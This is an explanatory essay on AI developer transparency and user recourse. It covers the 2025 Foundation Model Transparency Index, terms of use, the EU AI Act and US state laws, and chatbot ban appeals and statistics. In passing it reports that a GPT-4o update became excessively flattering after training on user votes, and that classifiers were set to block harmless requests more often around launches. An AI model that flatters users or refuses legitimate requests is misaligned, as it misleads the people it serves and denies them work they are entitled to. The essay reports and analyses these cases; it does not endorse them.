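The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens once people use it, including how the company enforces its usage policy. Each indicator has a definition, criteria for earning the point and an invented example of a good answer.

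In April 2025 Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to submit a report answering all the questions. One company declined because it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another because its staff were too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six more companies that they considered too important to leave out, using only what those companies had officially published. Two researchers then scored each answer independently. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 marks and settled the rest by discussion.

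Each company could then respond to its draft marks. On average, companies clarified or corrected 19 answers and gained nearly 10 points, about a quarter of the average final score. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise.

| Company | Score | Who wrote the report | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | Company | Businesses |
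| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Businesses |
| Anthropic | 46 | Researchers | Both |
| Google | 41 | Company | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Researchers | Both |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | Researchers | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | Researchers | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | Researchers | Consumers |
| xAI | 14 | Researchers | Both |

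Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the others 25. One reason is that a company can include unpublished information in its report, which outside researchers could never find. Companies unwilling to write a report may also be more secretive in general. To separate these two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public by nature, such as a change log. On these, companies that wrote reports scored 4.6 out of 6 and the others 3.5. That gap is proportionally much smaller, so how the researchers gathered information probably explains a good deal of the difference in total scores.

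The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses that build a model into their own products take on its risks, so they demand more information before buying. This fits the idea that large customers can pressure developers in ways ordinary chatbot users cannot. But four companies are a small sample, and one of them, Amazon, scored below average.

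### A lower average on a harder test

The 2025 average was far below the 2024 average of 58, but changes to the index may explain much of the fall. The researchers wrote 55 new indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and made some of the others stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the specific capabilities it trained the model to have.

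The list of companies also changed. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged only 21.5, while the nine companies that had also taken part in 2024 averaged 49. Of those nine, AI21 Labs fell by less than ten points, and the average for the other eight fell from about 53 to 47. The fall for returning companies was therefore closer to 6 points than to the overall 17, even before allowing for the harder questions. Some companies' scores changed much more, with IBM rising from 64 to 95, Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

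The answers themselves provide better evidence of growing secrecy. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power and AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, but neither company did so in 2025. OpenAI also explained in 2024 how human reviewers and automated systems detected misuse, and how repeated violations could lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. Its 2025 answer on enforcement contained only a sentence about the model declining to generate certain images.

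Companies also became less willing to take part. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which houses the project, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

### Whether safeguards work

Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their models could do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results help sell a model, but risk results might help someone sue the company.

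Company disclosures about safeguards added during training follow the same pattern. Eight companies listed these safeguards, and five explained which risks each was meant to reduce. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well the safeguards worked. No company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests behind this evidence.

Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which records the company's answers and marks, shows what earned the point. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 with and without extra safeguards against helping people make dangerous weapons. With the safeguards, 98.76% of its responses to requests that broke the usage policy were harmless. Testing the model both ways shows how much the safeguards add. However, most of the evidence cited concerns attacks stopped and harmful answers prevented, and does not show users how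 often the same safeguards block legitimate requests.

Five companies named the outside parties they had hired to test for risks. A separate indicator covers the terms of testing before release, such as who decides whether to publish the results and whether the developer paid for the work. Anthropic named several outside testers, including the British and American government AI institutes, but received no point on this indicator because it did not disclose those terms. Without them, readers cannot judge how free the testers were to report unfavorable results.

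### Enforcement, feedback and oversight

All 13 companies disclosed who may use their models and for what purposes, but they disclosed much less about how they apply these rules. They earned 19 of the 39 points available on three other indicators, which cover how a company detects and handles violations, how often it acts on them, and whether its policies differ by region. Some of those points required little disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI earned its point for regional differences by stating that its usage policy is the same everywhere.

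The marks for Anthropic and OpenAI show how two of the best-known chatbot companies did on the indicators closest to users' concerns.

| Did the company earn the point for... | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| evidence of how well its safeguards work? | Yes | Yes |
| explaining how it enforces its usage policy? | Yes | No |
| enforcement statistics? | Yes | No |
| a feedback channel and a summary of the feedback? | No | No |
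| explaining how it handles and publishes misuse incidents? | No | No |
| information about a body that reviews models before release? | Yes | Yes |
| information about protection for whistleblowers? | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI lets users rate answers with a thumbs up or down and has a public feedback form, but it confirmed that it publishes no summary of this feedback. The index's invented example of a good summary mentions slow responses, outdated information and models refusing too much. A real summary would show outsiders whether users often complained about wrongful refusals, but not how many of those complaints were justified.

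OpenAI's missing point for its enforcement process is harder to interpret. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI described classifiers, live monitoring and action against accounts in high-risk cases. In 2026, it also published a fuller account of its human reviewers and bans. The missing point therefore shows only that OpenAI answered that question poorly in 2025, not that it lacked an enforcement process or had disclosed nothing about one.

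Anthropic earned its point for statistics by reporting 690,000 banned accounts, 35,000 appeals and 1,000 successful appeals, a success rate of about 3%. That low rate could mean that nearly all the bans were correct or that reviewers rarely changed their minds, and Anthropic would have earned the point either way.

Earlier editions of the index had indicators on whether companies justified enforcement decisions to users and let them appeal. In 2025 the researchers replaced these with the indicators on enforcement statistics and regional differences. Statistics are useful for judging an appeals system as a whole, but a company can now score 100 without telling banned users why it banned them or letting them appeal.

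The indicator on oversight is also easy to satisfy. OpenAI cited its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results of its risk tests. Anthropic cited its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety framework, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. A company does not have to show that its oversight body can stop a release, and the index's example of a good answer describes an advisory board with non-binding recommendations. A company can also earn the point by stating that it has no oversight body.

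The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a separate scorecard by a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, looks more closely at who has power. It recommends that one company clarify who has decision-making authority, because outsiders cannot tell which internal body could halt a release over executives' objections. This focus is much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, which requires that the company could face consequences.

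Whistleblower protection matters to every other disclosure because employees are often the only people who know whether a published claim is true. OpenAI's policy bans retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and confirms that staff may go directly to regulators. The passage that earned Anthropic its point on the index mostly describes what the company "will" do, including establishing a policy to protect people who report breaches of its safety framework. The passage says that reports about the officer in charge can go to the board, but it doesn't mention outside oversight, which is among the index's criteria.

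A good policy may also fail in practice, which an audit of the policy's text alone would miss. The Future of Life Institute rated the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways.

### What a score measures

The index measures whether companies publish information but does not test whether that information is true, and a high score is not evidence that a company's models are safe. A company can also earn as much for admitting that it lacks a good practice as for having one. For example, it gets a point for disclosing either that it protects outside safety researchers from legal action or that it has no policy to do so. This makes sense for a measure of transparency, since users and researchers are better off knowing.

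Total scores can also hide differences that matter to users. OpenAI and DeepSeek finished only three points apart but earned their points in different areas. DeepSeek earned 44% of the points for computing power and none of those for monitoring its model after release. OpenAI earned none for computing power and 71% for monitoring. DeepSeek's disclosures are therefore more useful to someone studying the computing power behind AI, and OpenAI's are more useful to someone worried about misuse.

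The index also doesn't measure whether anyone can use what companies publish. When Wan and colleagues wrote reports for six companies, they also had an AI agent search the same official sources. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators. Most of it concerned what happens after release, the part of the index closest to users. The agent also made mistakes, including presenting irrelevant material as relevant. But if specialists overlook a published rule or contact form, a user with a blocked account could easily miss it too.

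The index may still improve what companies publish. Several companies released information for the first time to answer its questions. Almost all of IBM's answers followed the format of the examples the researchers supplied, which helps readers compare companies. It also illustrates O'Neill's worry about targets, because a company can learn to produce the kind of answer that scores well. The Stanford centre has partnerships with IBM and Google. The researchers state that these did not affect the scores, and they publish every answer with the reason for its mark so that others can check their judgements.

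### What the terms of use tell users

Every company earned the index's point for publishing its terms of use. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines what such terms contain for six services (ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat) from the point of view of a consumer in the European Union. The analysis uses copies of 21 documents saved on 6 November 2025.

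Two people read each service's terms and answered 59 questions about the service, what users may enter, how they may use its output, and their legal position. In 57 cases only one reader reported relevant information, and in another 29 the two reported different things, which together make up about a quarter of all the answers. One of the study's four readers, who had experience with legal terms, helped each pair agree. If researchers with instructions and examples disagree this often about what the documents say, ordinary users are unlikely to understand them fully.

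None of the six sets of terms clearly described the features that users would get, or gave any assurance about the service's performance, stability or accuracy. All of them disclaimed warranties for both paying and non-paying users. Users get 30 days' notice of new terms, but every company reserved the right to change the service itself without notice. It therefore appears that a company could make a classifier much stricter without warning and not break its contract.

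The terms make users solely responsible for ensuring that the model's output meets the company's rules, and users who fail can lose their accounts. But the terms give users no information about how the model works and no control over it. Pandit and colleagues argue that this imbalance may be unfair under EU consumer law, and that users cannot fulfil some of their responsibilities without breaking the terms.

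That is the researchers' legal argument, and a court might disagree. Consumer law can also make a contract term unenforceable, so a European user may still have a claim despite a disclaimer. The study left out help pages and other guidance unless the terms made them part of the contract, so a company may describe its features or appeals process there instead. This matters in a dispute because a company can usually rewrite a help page more easily than it can escape a contractual duty.

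### Promises to governments

In 2023 several leading AI developers also made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. In 2025 Jennifer Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that 16 companies were keeping these commitments. The researchers found the weakest evidence for the promise to protect model weights, the numerical parameters that someone would need to copy a model. Eleven of the 16 companies had published nothing about this by the end of 2024.

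These companies may still have had good security and kept their promises without saying so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies described how they protected their model weights, partly because the index prompted new disclosures. The two studies covered different groups of companies, so the figures do not show exactly how much practice improved. They do suggest that a specific question and a public score were enough to get some companies to publish information they could have released earlier.

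Some companies keep public records of their own progress. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* reports that the company has met ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, as part of its effort to have its risk frameworks independently validated. The certificate covers the company's management system, not how well its classifiers work.

### Why companies withhold information

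Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and was kept private to protect its competitive advantage. Google left 30 unanswered and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help people deliberately corrupt that data, and that figures on computing power could help competitors or attackers work out how it builds its models. It also cited the lack of agreed methods for measuring environmental effects.

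Some of these reasons are plausible. The exact rules of a classifier could help people evade it, and Anthropic defended its hidden limits on Fable 5 partly by arguing that visible safeguards are easier to get around. But a security reason to withhold one detail does not justify withholding everything related to it. Both Anthropic and Google earned the point for describing how they prevent the theft of their models, and Wan and colleagues think companies can disclose this much with little or no loss of security. The number of wrongful bans a company has reversed would be even less useful to an attacker.

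Developers may withhold information for fear of legal liability, even when disclosing it would not harm security. Copyright lawsuits, for example, give them a reason to say little about training data.

IBM's score shows that a company can disclose almost everything on the list and stay in business, but not that OpenAI or Google could do so without greater commercial harm. IBM sells to businesses that want this information, and it put the total cost of building one of its Granite models at about $10 million. A developer that has spent far more on a leading model has more to lose by revealing how that model was made.

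### What the law now requires

The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and it set penalties to start in August 2026. Developers can comply in several ways, one of which is to follow a code of practice written by 13 independent experts. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must follow the Act if they offer their models in the EU.

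By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney had not signed. The eight signatories averaged 45 in the index, against 34 for the others, but without IBM their average drops to 38. The code cannot explain much of this difference, because it appeared after companies had submitted their reports. The code has influenced at least one document. Google added harmful manipulation, a risk the code names, to its safety framework.

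The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, which Wan and colleagues expect to raise scores in future editions. It requires little other publication from developers of these models. Much of the information goes to regulators, including reports of serious incidents involving the most powerful models, and the code only encourages companies to consider publishing more. Regulators can still hold a developer accountable by questioning and fining it, but users and independent researchers will see little of the evidence. The Act covers individual complaints in separate provisions.

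California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, puts more emphasis on publication. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with extremely large amounts of computing power. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a safety framework. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but they must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

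SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and it protects certain employees who report serious dangers or breaches of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the largest developers, so public exposure may deter them more than the fine.

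New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, but gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers.

The 2025 index cannot show whether any of these laws work because companies submitted their reports in May and June 2025, before the EU's rules applied and before either governor had signed. To measure compliance, researchers would have to check whether each framework meets the law's requirements and then whether the company follows it. They can do the first check from public documents, but the second requires inspections, incident records or employees who are willing to talk.

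The two state laws do not cover most users' complaints. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Wrongly banning thousands of people would fall far below that threshold. A company could comply fully with SB 53 without publishing how many users it had banned, how many had appealed or how many had got their accounts back.

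## How complaints and appeals work at chatbot companies

A user's options when something goes wrong with a chatbot depend on how the company classifies the problem. Companies usually treat a complaint about a bad answer as product feedback, a ban as a decision the user can appeal, and the withdrawal of a model as a business decision that users can only protest. Only an appeal should lead to a new decision about the individual user. Anthropic publishes how many appeals against its bans succeed, but not how many bans were mistaken.

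### Refusals, warnings and harmful answers

If a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the user can rephrase it, try a rival product or press a thumbs-down button. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Thirty-two of them, including ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and the AI answers in Google Search, asked users for feedback.

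Pressing a chatbot's feedback button does not file an appeal. OpenAI's *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026) says users can appeal enforcement actions. Its examples of these actions include bans, warnings and limits on sharing content, but not refusals. Anthropic, by contrast, has an appeal form for requests that its filters flag.

Feedback can still change a model, sometimes for the worse. As Frik and colleagues recount, OpenAI reported in 2025 that a training signal based partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had helped make a GPT-4o update excessively flattering. Training on votes moves a model towards what most voters like, so other users may outvote someone with an unusual but legitimate request.

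Warnings matter more than refusals because they can lead to a ban. In its first report under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers 2024, OpenAI described an automated system that tracks each account's violations, sends warnings and may end access after repeated misuse. Users who think a warning is mistaken can appeal through the link in OpenAI's warning email or an online form. Anthropic asks users to send an email explaining the situation.

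People can also complain about answers the chatbot should have refused to give. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* directs them to a reporting tool inside the product and a separate form for illegal content. Claude users can press the thumbs-down button or write to a safety address, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an archived copy of the company's rules.

In September 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and asked ChatGPT about suicide and eating disorders. They used OpenAI's form to report the 20 most harmful answers, which included fictional suicide notes and plans for very low-calorie diets. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company answered only one report within two weeks and did not say which one it was answering.

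The test used a single account that sent 20 reports on the same day, and silence doesn't prove that nobody read them. It does show how reporting a chatbot differs from reporting a post on social media. OpenAI tells people who report content that it will let them know, "as appropriate", whether it has taken enforcement action. On a social network, that could mean removing another user's post. Here OpenAI's own model had written the harmful text, so there was no other user to punish, and it would have been more useful to learn whether OpenAI had changed the model.

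### Appealing a ban

An appeal against a ChatGPT ban starts with the link in the email announcing the ban. Users who cannot open that email can use an online form, and those who never received the email must use the support chat. OpenAI asks for the user's account and organisation identifiers, an explanation of how they used the service and, if they suspect that someone else used the account, dates and card details. People who have just lost access may struggle to find some of this information.

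To appeal a ban, an Anthropic user signs in to the banned account, which still works for this purpose, and fills in a form. This reduces the need to prove who owns the account, but it doesn't help someone who can no longer sign in.

| Problem | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken warning | Link in the warning email, or online form | Email |
| Mistaken ban | Link in the ban email, then online form, then support chat | Form available after logging in to the banned account |
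| Harmful answer | Reporting tool in the product, or form for illegal content | Thumbs-down button or email |
| Time limit for the company's reply | None stated | None stated |

OpenAI's rules give it considerable discretion. It "may" tell users the reasons for its decision and "may" reassess that decision after an appeal, but it commits to reversing the action if the appeal succeeds. It also warns that misusing the complaints process can lead to action against the user. In the 2024 report, OpenAI said that users could generally appeal an account closure and that a human would review the appeal, but the current rules do not include that assurance.

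Neither company publishes a deadline for replying, which is one of the conditions for a fair review in Abiri's proposal. Anthropic currently warns that replies are taking longer than usual because of a recent launch. Users may most need a quick reply around a launch, because Anthropic has set some classifiers to block harmless requests more often when it releases a more capable model.

Some bans have little to do with what a user asked the chatbot. OpenAI may deactivate an account because its owner has not completed an identity check, or suspend it because someone appears to have broken into it. Anthropic bans accounts created in countries where it does not offer its service. The evidence that would clear an innocent user therefore depends on the reason for the ban. A user wrongly placed in an unsupported country needs to prove their location, while a novelist banned for violent content needs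 a reviewer to read the conversation in context.

Users who lose an account can also lose years of conversations. Anthropic lets banned users export their data without contacting the company, though it may restrict the export depending on the violation. OpenAI's page on deactivated accounts does not mention exports.

European users can also ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The company normally has a month to reply. The copy may include old conversations and perhaps a record of what triggered the ban, but the request does not reopen the account.

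### A mass mistake in June 2026

Individual appeals work poorly when one fault affects many people at once. On 5 June 2026 some ChatGPT users lost access to their accounts. Pulsetic's copy of OpenAI's status log, *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), shows that OpenAI began investigating at 1:26 pm log time. Two hours later OpenAI acknowledged that "an issue caused some user accounts to be incorrectly suspended", and by 4:09 pm it had marked the problem as resolved.

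Some users were still locked out afterwards. In *Account Deactivated*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one person described getting a ban email on 5 June and then an automated rejection of their appeal. OpenAI's support account recommended appealing again but could not say how long a review would take. In another thread, *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, the support account acknowledged that a user's appeal might have gone through before the company introduced its wider fix.

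These are the users' own accounts, and some of the users may have deserved their bans. But the order of events shows how an appeal can fail even when the company later admits the error. A reviewer who relies on the same faulty record that caused the ban will probably uphold it. To catch the fault, someone has to notice that many similar appeals arrived together, then reopen the ones reviewers have already refused.

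Mass corrections also complicate the statistics. If a company discovers a bug and restores 10,000 accounts at once, it may not count any of them as successful appeals. The reversal rate could then stay low even in the month the company corrected its largest mistake.

### What the published figures show

Anthropic has published figures on bans and appeals for four half-year periods. The latest are in its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) and the earliest in its *Platform Security* (2025). The last three columns of the table are calculated from the rounded totals.

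| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Successful appeals | Appeals per 100 bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Successful appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1,100,000 | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

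The rates are approximate because some appeals concern bans from the previous half-year, and some appeals filed in June would still have been waiting for a decision when the period ended.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's account bans rose almost eightfold and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic does not explain either increase. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or its reviewers may have become more willing to admit them. A single faulty detector could also have caused a large batch of wrongful bans that reviewers then reversed.

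The kinds of ban in the total may have changed too. In August 2025 Anthropic described its bans as enforcement of its usage policy. By January 2026 it also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. Anthropic may have started counting more kinds of ban, or it may only have described the same count more fully. If the new total includes millions of bans for using Claude from unsupported countries, it is a poor measure of how well the company's classifiers recognise dangerous requests.

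The 42,000 successful appeals equal 0.37% of the bans, but the share of bans that were wrong may be higher because more than 96 in 100 were never appealed. If the unappealed bans were wrong as often as reviewers found the appealed ones to be, about 1.2 million users lost their accounts unfairly. That figure is probably too high because innocent people have more reason to appeal than spammers do. The published data are not enough to narrow the range between 42,000 and 1.2 million, and even that range assumes that the reviewers judged the appeals correctly.

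A low appeal rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic counts accounts rather than people, and someone running thousands of fake accounts will probably not appeal each ban. Some innocent users may also open a new account instead of appealing.

The reversal rate also depends on how well reviewers spot mistaken bans. Suppose two companies each receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 30 bans, so both report a reversal rate of 3%. At the first company, those 30 users were the only innocent ones, while at the second, 300 were innocent and the reviewers missed 270 of them.

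Outside reviewers could tell the two companies apart by examining 200 refused appeals from each. They should find no mistakes at the careful company and about 56 at the careless one. Checking a random sample of bans that nobody appealed would also show how many innocent users never complain. It would help to know the reasons for the bans, how many appeals were still waiting, how long decisions took and whether a person made them. Anthropic's summary figures include none of this.

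Social media offers a rough comparison. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed through internal complaint systems under the Digital Services Act. Anthropic's highest reversal rate is about a third of that. However, many of the platforms' decisions were about single posts, and a company might reasonably restore a borderline post more readily than an account that has repeatedly broken its rules.

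OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Its *Trust & transparency* gives the number of child-safety reports and government requests for user data, but no totals for bans or appeals. The company puts its EU counts in spreadsheets that accompany its yearly Digital Services Act reports.

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* reveals two problems with calculating an appeal rate from those spreadsheets. OpenAI counts warnings in the same category as suspensions of the service, so the total is not a number of bans. When one piece of content leads to several actions, such as a removal and a closed account, OpenAI also counts each action separately. Dividing complaints by actions would therefore give a lower figure than the share of banned users who complained. OpenAI cautions that its data may not be comparable with those of other services.

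Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), published under the same law, covers only the Claude.ai features within the law's scope. The worldwide totals are more useful for understanding bans in general, although the law does not prescribe how the company should count them.

### What feedback tools miss

The numbers cover people who found a way to complain. Frik and colleagues, a team of academics and eBay staff, studied why others may not find one. They asked 24 eBay specialists, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to rate the feedback tools of existing products. They then built a prototype and watched 13 eBay customers try to report an imagined problem with it, such as a biased, inaccurate or offensive answer.

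The thumbs-down button worked well for unhelpful answers. When the problem seemed more serious, some participants did not use it because they thought it only recorded a vote. They looked in the menus for a way to report the answer or wanted to discuss the problem with the chatbot. In existing products, reporting a legal problem usually took more steps than giving other feedback, and some mobile versions had no way to send feedback.

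The design of a complaint form can lead a company to underestimate certain harms. Every list of preset complaints covered answer quality, such as accuracy or tone, but only some included bias, harm or offensive content. A company that doesn't list bias as an option will receive fewer complaints about it and may wrongly conclude that it is rare.

Some participants doubted that anyone would read their feedback. After trying the prototype, they were more confident that the company paid attention to users and would try to fix problems, partly because the tool was clearly designed for AI. But the prototype was an interactive mock-up, and participants had seen no evidence that eBay had ever corrected anything because of a complaint, so their added confidence came only from the design. To justify that confidence, a company would have to tell users what happened to their reports.

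The study had only 13 participants, all eBay customers aged 36 to 70. They reported imaginary problems with shopping tools, which probably cause less distress than losing an account or a chatbot's answer about suicide.

### Companion users and responsibility for harm

Complaints are more personal when the user has a relationship with the chatbot. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions for four months to five years. Some used companion apps such as Replika, while others used ChatGPT or Claude as a friend or romantic partner.

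The interviewees described unsolicited sexual content, harassment and harm from the safeguards themselves, which some felt had stigmatised them instead of protecting them. Because the platforms offered no "meaningful" recourse, they dealt with problems mainly by limiting their own use, hiding it from others or resigning themselves to a loss of privacy. They described companies deflecting blame. They wanted rules for companions but opposed a ban.

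Eom and colleagues conclude that the company controls the model, its memory and its filters, while users are responsible for coping when any of them changes. The study is also relevant to disclosure, because these users often recognised the risks and carried on.

The researchers recruited through Reddit communities devoted to AI companions, so their interviewees were unusually committed and articulate. Interviews with twenty such people can show what kinds of harm existing complaint routes fail to address, but not how common those harms are. Most of these harms do not involve company action against a user's account, so an ordinary appeal form would not help. Someone distressed by a new safeguard needs a way to question the safeguard itself.

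### Withdrawing a model

The most visible complaint by chatbot users was about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, a decision that no appeal form covered. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, then replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Users objected so strongly that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. OpenAI later acknowledged that some people needed more time to adapt and preferred the older model's conversational style.

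The dispute continued after OpenAI restored the model. In September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model partway through a sensitive or emotional conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, analysed 61,846 public posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Besides the loss of a favourite product, users wrote about relationships and habits that had developed over months of use, argued that the replacement was not equivalent, and criticised how OpenAI had made and explained its decisions. Many also made specific demands about how a company should manage the life of a model.

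The study does not measure what ChatGPT users in general wanted. People who post under a campaign's hashtag mostly support the campaign, one person can write hundreds of posts, and Wu excluded replies, which may have contained more of the disagreement. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, also sorted the posts into their final categories.

The public protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months, which individual complaints probably would not have done, but OpenAI then withdrew the model a second time. The protest's initial success does not show that OpenAI was wrong to replace GPT-4o. The model had a history of flattering its users, and OpenAI presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. A company that always gave in to protests could end up keeping a model for its most popular feature even if that feature was also the most harmful.

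OpenAI could have made the August withdrawal fairer by announcing it in advance, publishing its reasons and evidence, and inviting comments while it could still change the plan. Companies' terms generally allow them to alter their services, so users had to rely on public pressure to get any of this. OpenAI keeps some dated versions of its models available for longer in its service for software developers. According to Wu, one from November 2024 remained available there after OpenAI removed the version used in ChatGPT.

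### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

EU law may open some of these systems to outside scrutiny. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. This category covers search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI counted about 185.6 million for ChatGPT's search feature in the six months to 30 September.

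It was not obvious that a chatbot counted as a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that the term should cover a service that composes an answer instead of returning a list of links. According to Search Engine Journal, the Commission now takes that view because ChatGPT can answer questions and search the web.

The designation does not necessarily help a user with a closed account. The Act's two most relevant rights are in Articles 20 and 21. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to a company about its decision, free of charge, and bars the company from deciding complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, which cannot impose a binding settlement.

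Articles 20 and 21 apply to online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information at a user's request and disseminate it to the public. The Act defines search engines separately. Its extra duties for very large services cover both platforms and search engines, but Articles 20 and 21 are not among those duties. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine therefore does not by itself give its users the rights in either article.

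Other parts of ChatGPT may qualify as a platform. Users can publish customised versions of the chatbot in a public store, which is closer to posting on a social network than to a private conversation. OpenAI accepts that Article 20 lets users challenge "certain moderation decisions" and includes ChatGPT, the store and its developer forum in its report. If OpenAI removes a user's customised chatbot from the store, that user seems to have a stronger claim than someone banned over a private chat. The banned user could argue that the ban also ended access to the public features, but the Act's wording leaves unclear whether that is enough.

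A search engine can also handle complaints when these articles do not clearly require it to. Maynard found in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that Google Search logged 17.8 million internal complaints in the second half of 2025. This figure does not cover Gemini or show how Google treats banned chatbot users.

The designation mostly adds oversight of the whole service. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections. KPMG notes that very large search engines must also undergo a yearly external audit. Other obligations include giving approved researchers access to data, and breaking the rules can bring fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue (Fernandez,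 2026, *ChatGPT is now a very large online search engine in the EU*).

None of these duties requires anyone to reopen a particular account, but they could help answer questions that the published totals leave open. If regulators accept that frequent wrongful bans threaten freedom of expression, OpenAI would have to assess that risk, and an auditor could check whether it had done so properly. Approved researchers could ask for data on refused appeals and uncontested bans. It is uncertain whether the rules will cover these matters, because many questions about the designation will be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

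## The record of appeals and audits in older systems

Long before chatbots became popular, social media companies used software to suspend accounts and employers used it to screen job applicants. Appeals and audits of these decisions have since built up a record. Outside reviewers have often found mistakes when they have seen the evidence, but companies have frequently withheld the evidence, ignored the result or published nothing.

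### Two ways to challenge a platform in the EU

Articles 20 and 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act let users challenge an online platform's decisions without going to court. Both articles cover decisions to remove or demote a post, stop it from earning money, or suspend an account. They also cover a platform's refusal to act on reported content, so the target of an abusive post can complain as well as the person who wrote it.

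Under Article 20, users complain to the platform, which must respond promptly, give reasons and reverse unjustified decisions. Qualified staff must supervise the process, and software alone may not decide a complaint. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026) is a written question to the European Commission about how it enforces that ban. A platform could try to comply with the ban by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes.

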